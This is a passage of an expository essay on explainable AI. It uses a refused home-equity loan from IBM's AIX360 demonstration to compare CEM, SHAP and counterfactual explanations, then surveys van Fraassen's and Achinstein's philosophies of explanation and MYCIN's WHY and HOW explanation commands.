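# Explaining AI systems by answering the questions users have, asked and unasked

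## What it means to explain by answering questions: a refused loan

Explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for making AI systems understandable to people. The field exists because many machine-learning models, especially neural networks, turn inputs into outputs through arithmetic that even specialists struggle to follow. What counts as understandable depends on who wants to understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, compares several official definitions. US banking regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD focuses on people affected by a decision, who should get easy-to-understand information about how the system arrived at it.

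One way to help that person is to treat an explanation as a set of answers to her questions, including those she never asks. The more common practice is to run an explanation method on the model and show her the result. A refused loan is a convenient example because a well-documented demonstration of one exists.

### Mary's application

IBM Research published the software toolkit AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) in 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a collection of eight explanation methods with tutorials and a web demonstration. In the demonstration, a bank uses a neural network to decide on credit applications. The data come from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and record real homeowners' applications for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), which lets them borrow against the value of their house. Applicants asked for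 between $5,000 and $150,000.

The network in IBM's tutorial for AI Explainability 360 is small, with only 262 adjustable numbers. It takes in 23 facts from an applicant's credit report, passes them through ten intermediate units and produces two scores, one for "Good" and one for "Bad". "Bad" means that the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a payment at some point in a two-year period. The network classifies about 72 per cent of unseen applicants correctly. A readable logistic model in the same tutorial does slightly better, so IBM presumably included the network to give the explanation methods an opaque model to explain.

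The applicant is Mary, and the bank turns her down. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, print the page she sees. It is a re-creation, which the earlier paper *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes as a high-fidelity copy of IBM's original. Under the word "Denied", the page lists three things that would all need to improve:

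- the average age of her accounts, from 73 months to 80;
- the percentage of her accounts that were never delinquent (never behind on payment), from 87 to 89;
- the number of months since her most recent credit inquiry, leaving out the last seven days, from 0 to 2.

The page adds that the inquiry is the most important of these to improve first.

These figures come from the Contrastive Explanations Method, or CEM. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the idea behind it from medical diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The fever is a "pertinent positive" because its presence supports the diagnosis, and the chills are a "pertinent negative" because the diagnosis depends on their absence. Pertinent negatives matter to a refused applicant because they are the things missing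 from her record that would have changed the decision.

CEM finds them by search. Write *x*₀ for Mary's record and *δ* for a set of changes to it. The method looks for the *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*c* · *f*(*x*₀, *δ*) + *β*‖*δ*‖₁ + ‖*δ*‖₂² + *γ*‖(*x*₀ + *δ*) − AE(*x*₀ + *δ*)‖₂²

The term *f* is large while the network still classifies the changed record as "Bad", and reaches its minimum once the score for "Good" exceeds the score for "Bad" by a chosen margin. The next two terms penalise change. The *β* term pushes most entries of *δ* to exactly zero, so that only a few features change, and the squared term keeps those changes small. In the last term, AE stands for an autoencoder, a second network that has learned to reconstruct typical records. It reconstructs unusual records badly, so the term penalises implausible results. The constants *c*, *β* and *γ* set the relative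 weights of the terms.

IBM's tutorial runs the search without the autoencoder, which lets CEM propose an impossible record for another refused applicant, number 1272. It raises this person's satisfactory accounts from 17 to a little over 21 while leaving the total number of accounts at 19. The network would approve that record, even though nobody can have more satisfactory accounts than total accounts. The tutorial's search also only raises values, so it cannot propose fewer recent inquiries, although the data dictionary lists a high count as a mark of risk. The tutorial ranks features by the size of the proposed change relative to how much the feature varies across applicants. If Mary's page uses the same rule to decide what is "most important", the inquiry comes first because it needs the largest relative change, which is different from having the largest effect on her score.

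### What the page answers and what it leaves open

Dhurandhar and colleagues designed CEM to answer the question "why is input x classified in class y?". Sovrano and Vitali describe its output on the credit page as answering the narrower question of which minimal actions would change the outcome. Mary can have both questions and many others.

| Mary's question | What the page gives her |
|---|---|
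| What did the bank decide? | Denied, on a predicted risk of "Bad" |
| Why? | Three values fall outside "the acceptable range" |
| What must change, and by how much? | Three factors, each with a present value and a target |
| Where should I start? | With the inquiry |
| What kind of system decided? | A neural network, with CEM for the suggestions |
| What is an inquiry, and do all kinds count? | Nothing |
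| How do I bring these changes about? | Nothing |
| Why do these factors matter so much? | Nothing |
| When can I reapply? | No date, only targets, two of them in months |

An inquiry is a request to see someone's credit report. Lenders make "hard" inquiries when a person applies for credit, and these can lower the person's credit score. "Soft" inquiries, such as checking one's own report, do not.

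These changes are harder to make than they look. An account that was once delinquent stays in that category, so Mary can raise her percentage of never-delinquent accounts only by adding clean accounts or waiting for old delinquent ones to drop off her report. Suppose she has 23 accounts, three of them with a late payment. Opening four new accounts would raise the percentage to 89 per cent, but it would also lower the average age of her accounts from 73 months to about 62, further from the target of 80, and each application could add a hard inquiry. CEM outputs values at which the network's answer would change, but it doesn't show how Mary could reach them.

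### Questions asked and unasked

Sovrano and Vitali sort questions like Mary's using terms adapted from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory of explaining. The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, here the refusal or, more broadly, the system that produced it. The *explainee* is the person who receives the explanation, Mary. An *explicit question* is one she asks. An *implicit question* is one she has not asked but needs answered in order to understand. Mary may well ask why the bank refused her and never think to ask whether checking her own report counts as an inquiry, though a wrong guess could put her off checking it. Lecturers routinely answer implicit questions when they open with an overview for students who know nothing about the subject and so have no questions yet.

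Software usually knows too little about a user to infer her implicit questions from her background. Sovrano and Vitali therefore use generic question forms, which they call *archetypes*, such as why, how, what for, what if and when. Applying an archetype to one aspect of the explanandum gives an *archetypal question*, such as "What is a credit inquiry?" or "Why does the age of an account matter?". The exact wording is secondary, since "why" and "what is the reason" mean the same thing. Combining Mary's three factors with the five archetypes above already gives fifteen questions, not all of them sensible.

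Questions about a model also differ in scope. Arya and colleagues call an explanation *local* if it concerns a single prediction and *global* if it describes the behaviour of the entire model. Mary's page is a local explanation. A data scientist who has to approve a model before the bank uses it wants a global one, so the tutorial trains a separate model that is simple enough to read in full. It predicts "Bad" for applicants with at most 17 satisfactory accounts if their consolidated risk score is 75 or lower, and for applicants with more than 17 if their score is 72 or lower. This rule covers every applicant and is right about 70 per cent of the time, but it would tell Mary little about what to do next.

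### Feature attribution: how much did each thing count?

The bank could have shown Mary a different kind of output. *Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. A widely used method of this kind is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. For a model with *M* features, the contributions satisfy

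*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*_M

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for this applicant. The baseline *φ*₀ is the output we would expect if we knew none of her features, in effect the average over applicants. Each remaining *φ* is the contribution of one feature, positive or negative. The baseline and the contributions add up exactly to *f*(*x*), a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

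A small example, with invented numbers and a model that is not IBM's, shows where the contributions come from. Suppose the model uses only Mary's three factors to predict the probability that an applicant will repay on time. The average applicant gets 60 per cent and Mary gets 40, so the method divides the 20-point gap among the three factors. It starts from the average and fills in Mary's values one at a time, averaging over other applicants' values for the factors not yet filled in.

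Reveal the age of her accounts first, and the expected output falls from 60 to 57. Reveal the recent inquiry next, and it falls to 44. In that order, age costs Mary 3 points and the inquiry 13. Now reverse the two. The inquiry takes the output from 60 to 51, and age then takes it from 51 to 44, so the inquiry costs 9 points and age costs 7. The order matters because, in this model, a recent inquiry does more damage to someone whose accounts are young. Her payment record costs 4 points wherever it comes. SHAP settles the matter by averaging over every possible order, six of them for three features, which gives −11 for the inquiry, −5 for age and −4 for the payment record:

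0.60 − 0.11 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.40

With 23 features there are too many orders to go through, so software usually approximates the average or exploits the structure of particular models. Lundberg and Lee show that averaging over orders gives the only set of contributions that satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. A missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more, whichever other features are present.

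Each number measures how far a feature moved this prediction from the average one. That answers one reading of "why", and *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists feature attribution as a common technique for why and why-not explanations. It does not answer "What should I change?". The −11 compares Mary with applicants in general, so it is not the gain she would see from letting two months pass. To find that gain, someone would have to change the value in her record and run the model again.

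### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the answer?

A *counterfactual explanation* names changes to the input that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the form for people affected by automated decisions, and its example is also a loan. The bank refused an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. In the general definition, a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had different values and everything else stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible, so that the explanation describes the closest possible world in which the outcome differs.

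Mary's three targets fit this form. If her accounts had averaged 80 months, 89 per cent of them had never been delinquent and her last inquiry had been two months old, the network would have classified her as "Good". Arya and colleagues therefore treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as closely related. The phrase "acceptable range" on Mary's page could mislead. An average of 80 months would be enough for her if the other two changes were also made and the rest of her record stayed the same, but it is not a minimum for every applicant.

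Mohseni and colleagues class counterfactuals as how-to explanations because they describe what would have to be different for another result. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help a person understand a decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what could change the result in future. They also noted that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person are easier to alter than others, and suggested offering several counterfactuals. Even several would not explain how an applicant could raise their income by £15,000 a year.

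### One output or a set of answers

These methods remain in everyday use. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses the same HELOC data, changes the scenario to a request for a higher credit card limit, and includes feature importance and counterfactuals among its three commonly used methods. CEM, SHAP and counterfactuals answer different questions, but somebody usually chooses the method in advance, and everyone in Mary's position sees the same kind of result. This is a *single-output explanation*. Arya and colleagues call an explanation *static* if it does not change in response to feedback from the person receiving it, and they note that their own toolkit, like most of the literature in 2019, concentrates on static explanations. An *interactive* explanation lets people explore the details or ask for other kinds of explanation until they are satisfied.

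Explaining by answering questions starts with the questions that Mary has or is likely to have, then looks for something that answers each one. An explanation method may supply some of the answers, as CEM's three targets do for "What must change?". But even a method that works well will leave some questions unanswered. For example, the network's 262 numbers don't record the difference between a hard and a soft inquiry, so that answer has to come from a document about credit reports.

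## Two philosophical accounts of explanations as answers: van Fraassen and Achinstein

Philosophers of science debated whether explanations are answers to questions long before XAI existed. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein were reacting against the model in Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948), which treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises must be true and include a law of nature that the argument needs, and the explanandum must follow from them. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen gives an everyday example that fits this model. If you put two kilograms of copper at 60 °C into three kilograms of water at 20 °C, both reach 22.5 °C. Copper needs a tenth as much heat as water to warm by one degree, and by the law of conservation of energy the heat the copper loses equals the heat the water gains. So 0.1 × 2 × (60 − *T*) = 1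 × 3 × (*T* − 20), which gives *T* = 22.5. Hempel and Oppenheim described scientific explanations as answers to why-questions, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, but the person asking has no role in their test.

Some persistent counterexamples weakened the model. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, yet only the height seems to explain the shadow. Another counterexample is paresis, a disease that strikes only people with untreated syphilis. A doctor who says "because you had untreated syphilis" has explained a patient's paresis, even though few people with untreated syphilis develop it. Hempel's later version for statistical cases required the premises to make the outcome highly probable, and untreated syphilis doesn't make paresis highly probable.

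### Van Fraassen: topic, contrast class and relevance

Van Fraassen's solution was to bring in the person asking. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a statement counts as an answer only in relation to a question, much as a woman is a daughter only in relation to her parents. He represents a why-question as a triple, *Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩:

- *P* is the *topic*, the fact that the questioner wants explained;
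- *X* is the *contrast class*, a set containing *P* and the alternatives to it that the questioner has in mind;
- *R* is the *relevance relation*, which fixes the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a cause, a motive or a function.

Speakers rarely spell out *X* and *R*, so the same sentence can express different questions. Someone who asks why blood circulates through the body may want to hear that the heart pumps it or that it carries oxygen to the tissues, and these answers differ in *R*.

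The encyclopedia entry gives an example in which only *X* changes. Art is a vegan who is allergic to chocolate, and he ate fruit for dessert. Let *P* be "Art ate fruit", and let *R* pick out his reasons for choosing one dessert over another. The right answer is that he is a vegan if the alternative in *X* is "Art ate ice cream", and that he is allergic to chocolate if the alternative is "Art ate chocolate". This assumes that the ice cream contains no chocolate and the chocolate contains no milk. Both answers are true in either case, but neither answers the other question.

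The same applies to questions about paresis. A mother who asks why her eldest son has the disease is comparing him with his brothers, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis and they did not. If someone asks the same question after hearing that everyone in the son's country club had untreated syphilis, they are comparing him with the other members, and the question has no answer.

The methods that could explain Mary's refused loan also use different contrasts. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and a counterfactual explanation compares her refusal with an approval. If she wants to know why the bank refused her but approved her sister, she needs a comparison of their two records, which neither method makes unless someone sets it up that way.

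A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*", where *A* must bear the relation *R* to the pair ⟨*P*, *X*⟩. The answer is true if *P* and *A* are true and the other members of *X* are false. For van Fraassen, "because" signals only that *A* is the kind of reason the questioner wants.

The form of the answer also shows that the questioner assumes *P* is true, the alternatives are false and some relevant *A* is true. When one of these assumptions is false, the right response may be to correct it. Wesley Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, uses the question "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" As far as Salmon knew, Hoffa had disappeared, but nobody had established that he was murdered. Similarly, if Mary asks why her salary counted against her, but the network never received her salary as an input, any answer starting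 with "because" would mislead her.

Van Fraassen grades an answer on how probable *A* is, how far it favours *P* over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. An answer can favour *P* without making it likely, and even while lowering its probability. For example, if there are 1,000 possible outcomes, *P* might be one of ten that start with a probability of 0.099 each. An answer that lowers *P* to 0.090 and puts every other outcome at about 0.001 favours *P*, because *P* is now far more probable than any alternative.

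To show why other answers matter, van Fraassen describes a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men because women more often apply to departments with low admission rates. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. When Janet is rejected, "Janet is a woman" looks like a reason, but once we know that she applied to study history, her sex makes no difference to the probability that she was rejected. Her choice of department is therefore the better answer.

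Van Fraassen is less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest. Anyone who asks why *P* happened already knows that it did, so for them its probability is 1 and no answer can raise it. He therefore judges answers against only part of what the questioner knows, and he concedes that neither he nor earlier writers can say much about how to choose that part.

### Can anything explain anything?

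Van Fraassen thinks that relevance also solves the problem of the flagpole, because a change of context can reverse the direction of explanation. In his story, a maid says that a French nobleman killed a servant he loved, then built a tower tall enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In this context, van Fraassen suggests, the shadow explains the height of the tower. Salmon objects that the nobleman's earlier wish for a long shadow explains the height, since effects do not explain their causes. The objection seems right, because the tower would be just as tall if clouds had hidden the sun every evening since he built it.

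Kitcher and Salmon's *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987, reprinted by Salmon in 1997) makes the more general objection that van Fraassen's formal definition puts no restriction on *R*. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, so a critic can take any true statement *A* and any fact *P* and define *R* as the relation that holds only between *A* and ⟨*P*, *X*⟩. *A* is then relevant by definition, and "because *A*" counts as an explanation of *P*.

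Salmon illustrates the problem by asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, as opposed to any other day that year or not in that year at all. *R* is astral influence, and *A* is an accurate description of the sky at Kennedy's birth. If an astrologer has a theory on which *A* made death on that date certain, the answer does well on all of van Fraassen's criteria. Astronomical records make *A* practically certain, it favours the actual date as strongly as possible, and, for someone who accepts the astrology, no rival answer does better. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that almost anything can explain almost anything if van Fraassen leaves *R* unrestricted, but that restricting it would require him to say which relations are explanatory, which brings back the old problems about laws and causes.

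Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen with an argument they credit to Alan Richardson. They point out that van Fraassen did restrict relevance, writing that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science does not recognise astral influence, so the right response is to reject the astrological question, which leaves no answer to grade. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context.

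Lloyd and Anderson add that rejecting a question also requires scientific grounds. In their example, Dick hears someone ask whether smoking history explains why one person in a study developed lung cancer and the others did not. He can't dismiss the question just because a tarot reader told him that smoking is irrelevant. Unless he has a scientific theory that rules smoking out, the most he can say is that he doesn't know the answer.

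This reply deals with astrology but only partly answers the objection. Salmon knew about van Fraassen's informal remarks and complained that the formal theory leaves the restriction out. Lloyd and Anderson take the restriction from the science of the day, which they think is its only possible source. That may be enough for scientific explanation. It is less clear that it works for why-questions in general, since nothing in the meaning of "why" requires a causal or scientifically respectable reply, as Shaheen (2010) argues in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*.

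For a refused loan, the restriction would have to come from knowledge of what the network computes. "Because she is a Capricorn" and "because a lender checked her credit report this month" have the same grammar and may both be true of Mary, so only facts about the network can show that one of them is relevant to the refusal.

### Achinstein: explaining as an act

Van Fraassen also assumes that every explanation answers a why-question. Salmon once agreed but came to doubt it. If someone asks how mammals other than bats came to New Zealand, the answer is that people arrived in boats and later imported other animals. That explains how the mammals got there without explaining why anyone brought them. The philosopher Charles Cross extended van Fraassen's triple to how-questions in 1991, but Mary's question "What is an inquiry?" asks neither why nor how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's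 *Scientific Explanation* notes that the standard philosophical models were meant to cover only why things happen, not, for example, what a word means or how to bake a pie.

Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts from the act of explaining, which he classes as an *illocutionary act*. The philosopher J. L. Austin used this term for an act that someone performs in saying something, such as promising or warning. In a passage that Salmon quotes, Achinstein writes that explaining is "typically performed by uttering words in certain contexts with appropriate intentions". Austin distinguished such an act from the utterance's *perlocutionary effect*, its effect on the hearer. A lifeguard who shouts "The current is strong!" has warned the swimmers even if the shout doesn't have the perlocutionary effect of getting them out of the water.

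Achinstein's definition concerns a speaker *S* who explains *q* by uttering *u*. If *Q* is the question "Why did Nero fiddle?", then *q* is Nero's fiddling. Two conditions must hold:

- *S* utters *u* with the intention that doing so will make *q* understandable;
- *S* believes that *u* expresses a correct answer to *Q*.

Neither condition requires the answer to be correct or the hearer to understand it. Achinstein defines understanding separately. A person understands *q* if there is a *complete content-giving proposition* that she knows to be a correct answer to *Q*. Roughly, such a proposition states in full what the questioner wants to know. Someone who asks why Nero fiddled wants a reason, and "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" gives one. Similarly, Mary would understand what an inquiry is if there were a full definition that she knew to be a correct answer to her question.

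Salmon finds this circular. He asks what connects Nero's happiness, but not Caesar's assassination on the Ides of March, to Nero's fiddling. Hempel had tried to say what the connection must be so that people could work out whether happiness was the reason, whereas Achinstein's test requires them to know already that "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is correct. Achinstein anticipated this criticism and replied to it, but Salmon was not convinced. The gap is much like the one in van Fraassen's theory. A sentence that begins "The reason the bank refused you is ..." has the right form however it ends, but someone still has to find out whether it is true.

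The act of explaining comes first in Achinstein's theory because words alone do not determine whether something is an explanation. Suppose John feels ill this morning. His doctor explains his condition by saying, "He drank too much last night." His wife says the same words to criticise him, and a friend could use them to excuse his absence from work. The proposition is the same each time, so it cannot make the doctor's remark an explanation. Achinstein therefore identifies an explanation with an ordered pair, ⟨*x*, *y*⟩, in which *x* is a proposition and *y* is the type of act, explaining. The wife's remark has the same *x* as the doctor's, but its *y* is criticising.

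An explanation can be correct and still be a bad one for its audience, who may find it too technical or have no interest in it. Achinstein deals with this by means of *instructions*, which fix what counts as an acceptable answer. One instruction might be to cite a law, another to name a cause, and another to describe what happens at the microscopic level. A set of instructions is appropriate for an audience if:

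- the audience does not yet understand *q* in a way that satisfies the instructions;
- some answer satisfies them and would enable the audience to understand *q* in that way;
- the audience is interested in understanding *q* in that way;
- understanding it in that way would be valuable to the audience.

It is also enough if the explainer reasonably believes all this. Achinstein uses historical examples to argue that no single set of instructions suits all of science, let alone all explaining. The instruction "use only terms that an ordinary applicant knows" might suit someone explaining the refusal to Mary, but it would be a poor guide for explaining the network to the data scientist who has to approve it. The conditions do not require the audience to have asked anything, so they can be met when the question is implicit.

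### Why the theory is hard to program

Achinstein based his theory partly on how English speakers use the word "explain". People explain what a word means or how a lock works as readily as they explain why a bridge fell, so he treats why-questions as one kind among many. *Q* can be any question whose answer would make something understandable, so he doesn't need a fixed list of the other kinds. The explainer works out from the situation which question to answer.

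A programmer cannot leave so much to the situation, because software needs a way to choose which questions to answer and which instructions to follow, usually with little information about the user's knowledge and interests.

Checking the answers is no easier. Achinstein argues that formal models such as Hempel's cannot succeed, because they try to meet two requirements, and any model that meets one violates the other. The first is that the particular facts used to explain a particular event must not entail it on their own, so that the explanation needs laws. The second is that the truth of the explaining statements must be the only thing anyone has to check against the world, with logic settling the rest. Salmon, who had spent years developing a formal model, agrees that the requirements conflict. If they are right, a program cannot determine from the form of true statements about Mary's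 record alone that they explain the refusal.

Intention is also a problem. CEM probably doesn't intend anything when it outputs three targets, although the people who designed the page around them may well have intended to make the refusal understandable. Sovrano and Vitali avoid the problem by redefining the illocutionary act for software in terms of answering implicit questions.

### Words, intention and effect

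Whether the bank has succeeded in explaining its decision to Mary depends on whether we judge by the words, the intention behind them or their effect on her.

Hempel and Oppenheim judge an explanation only by what it says. It fails if a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone read it. Van Fraassen also judges what someone said, but as an answer to a question. For him, a true statement fails if it is irrelevant or favours *P* over the wrong alternatives, as a statement about Art's allergy does when the alternative the questioner had in mind was ice cream.

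On Achinstein's definition, a speaker who lacks the right intention or belief has not explained anything. A clerk who reads the three targets aloud only because company policy requires it, and doesn't care whether Mary follows, has given no explanation, not even a poor one. Neither has a clerk who blames the recent inquiry while believing that the real reason was something else. A clerk who sincerely gives the wrong reason has explained the refusal, though incorrectly, and one who gives the right reason to a distracted Mary has explained it correctly even if she takes nothing in.

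If explanations are judged by their effect on the hearer, that last explanation fails, and so does any other that doesn't improve Mary's understanding, however accurate and well meant it was. The same text may succeed with a credit analyst. The result also depends heavily on how the effect is measured. If a researcher asks Mary whether she feels she understands, a fluent but false explanation can pass. Achinstein's definition of understanding is stricter because it requires her to know a correct answer, so a researcher using it would have to test what she had learned.

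Research on XAI uses more than one of these tests. Degree of Explainability, a metric that scores a text by the questions it can answer, is computed from the text alone, while a quiz given to users after they read an explanation measures its effect on them. A high score on the metric is therefore not evidence that a reader like Mary has understood the text, and users can do badly on the quiz even when the text contains the answer.

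## From MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands to questions collected from users

Achinstein leaves the explainer to choose which question to answer, but the designers of early explanation programs had to choose in advance. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge.

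Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. For example, if an organism is spherical and gram-negative (negative in a standard dye test), Rule 009 concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*. This number, a *certainty factor*, measures how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. The programmers built all the rules from 60 basic components and gave each component a template for translating it into English, so MYCIN could print any rule as readable text, including rules added later.

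MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule behind the program's latest question in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, added HOW, and built a record of the consultation that both commands could search.

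### How WHY climbs and HOW descends

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks for rules that draw conclusions about identity. If it doesn't yet have a fact that one of those rules needs, finding that fact becomes a new goal. MYCIN then tries other rules that could supply the fact, or asks the doctor. The record of these steps is the *history tree*, which stores each goal, the rules MYCIN tried and whether they succeeded. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation with three goals, each serving the one above it:

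- the identity of the organism, which MYCIN pursues with Rule 003;
  - the organism's category, which Rule 003 needs and MYCIN pursues with Rule 037;
    - whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, which Rule 037 needs and MYCIN asks as question 15.

Suppose the doctor responds to question 15 by typing WHY. MYCIN first restates the command as a full question about why it is important to determine where the patient caught the infection. It then moves up one level, to the goal of determining the organism's category, and prints the rule that uses the answer to help reach that goal. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes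 *E. coli*.

If the user enters WHY a second time, MYCIN explains how the category serves the top goal. Rule 003 uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The blood culture came from a normally sterile source, so if the organism responds to air as a member of the category does, that is strong evidence for that member.

HOW traces MYCIN's reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY. MYCIN numbers the statements in its answers, and the doctor can type HOW followed by one of the numbers. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, meaning that the organism grows without oxygen. If the doctor asks how it established the result of the dye test, it prints "You said so" and refers the doctor to question 11. HOW can also show how MYCIN will pursue goals it has not yet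 reached.

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, during the consultation or afterwards. If a doctor asked how MYCIN knew that the organism was *E. coli*, it listed the evidence with a running total. In Scott and colleagues' example, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the figure to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The amount each rule added depended on when it was applied, because MYCIN scaled new evidence by the doubt that remained. The last rule's evidence was worth about 0.42 on its own. It added 0.19 to a total of 0.55, but would have added 0.29 if it had come straight after the doctor's suggestion. MYCIN reported these increases in the order they occurred, whereas SHAP deals with a similar effect by averaging over every order.

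### The questions MYCIN's designers expected

Scott and colleagues advise anyone building such a system to decide first what basic types of questions it should answer. They write that for MYCIN they "tried to anticipate all types of questions a user might ask". For questions about a particular consultation, they arrived at five types:

- what value MYCIN had found for something, such as the organism's class;
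- how it knew that value;
- how it had used a piece of information;
- why it had not tried to find something out;
- what a particular rule had contributed.

The second type included questions about rejected possibilities, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. To answer, the program looked for rules that could have identified streptococcus and reported what had prevented it from using them. Separate question types covered MYCIN's general medical knowledge, so a doctor could ask whether blood is normally sterile or what dose of streptomycin the program recommended.

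MYCIN analyzed English questions only superficially. It used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to replace synonyms with a standard term, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to find the question's type. A small routine written for that type then searched the history tree or the rules and filled in the blanks of a prepared answer. Doctors could phrase a question in several ways, but it had to fit a type the designers had provided. It also had to name the organism or culture explicitly, because MYCIN did not use earlier questions to interpret later ones.

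The team later collected examples of poor answers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available and what the user and MYCIN had already discussed. The history also mentions a later survey of 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a medical advice system. The survey doesn't show whether MYCIN's explanations would have satisfied them.

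### Clancey and the tetracycline rule

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, recalls joining the project in January 1975 and soon getting lost in the medical jargon. That April he wrote an essay about a rule that puzzled him because he knew what all its words meant but could not see why it was correct. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

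Tetracycline is an antibiotic that binds to growing bone in young children and permanently discolours their teeth, an effect people do not want. The rule leaves out this reasoning and goes straight from the patient's age to the decision about the drug. MYCIN could show that it had used the rule and which goal the rule served. But however many times a doctor typed WHY, it could not give the reason about teeth, because nobody had recorded it.

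Nothing in the rule itself indicates that its purpose is to protect a child's teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to make an exception, for example if no other drug is likely to save the child's life.

In MYCIN, WHY always meant "Which rule needs the current piece of information, and what goal does that rule serve?" In van Fraassen's terms, the designers had chosen one relevance relation for every user. Davis himself had pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other readings of the question, including "Why is this rule correct?"

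These other readings became important when Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students in a tutoring program called GUIDON. An experienced doctor may need only a reminder of a rule, but a student has to understand and remember it. MYCIN could not give the reasons for its rules, and many physicians couldn't either when Clancey asked them to justify rules they followed. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not repeating steps they normally took. He concluded that the experts had learned to skip the intermediate steps because these rarely change from one patient to the next, and had not hidden their reasoning when they wrote the rules.

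A trace can also mislead about causes. In another of Clancey's examples, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. Repeated WHYs show that MYCIN uses the answer to determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, and uses that to determine whether the patient has taken steroids. The rule behind the last step infers that a patient whose immune system is not suppressed has not taken steroids. This avoids another question but reverses the causal order, since steroids suppress the immune system. MYCIN prints such rules in the same form as rules that follow the causal order.

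Users might also ask why MYCIN's questions come in a particular order. MYCIN tries rules in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN may ask about alcohol first because someone typed that rule in earlier. A student who assumed there was a medical reason would learn a strategy that the program didn't have. The order of conditions within a rule often does reflect a medical strategy, but MYCIN has no record of it.

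### How much justification is enough?

Clancey thinks some rules need only a short justification. For "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant", it is enough to say that the rule rests on common knowledge. Rules that identify an organism from its properties, or that follow from a definition, are almost as easy to justify. Causal rules are harder because anyone can ask for a further cause behind the one given. An explanation of the tetracycline rule, for example, could go as far as the theory of chemical bonding.

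In practice, people stop asking why when they reach something familiar. Few readers who learn that the drug discolours teeth go on to ask why that is bad. Clancey therefore suggests connecting a rule to a general pattern that the reader already knows. To test the idea, he wrote a program that restated the facts used in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a typical infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that these organisms normally live in the mouth and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

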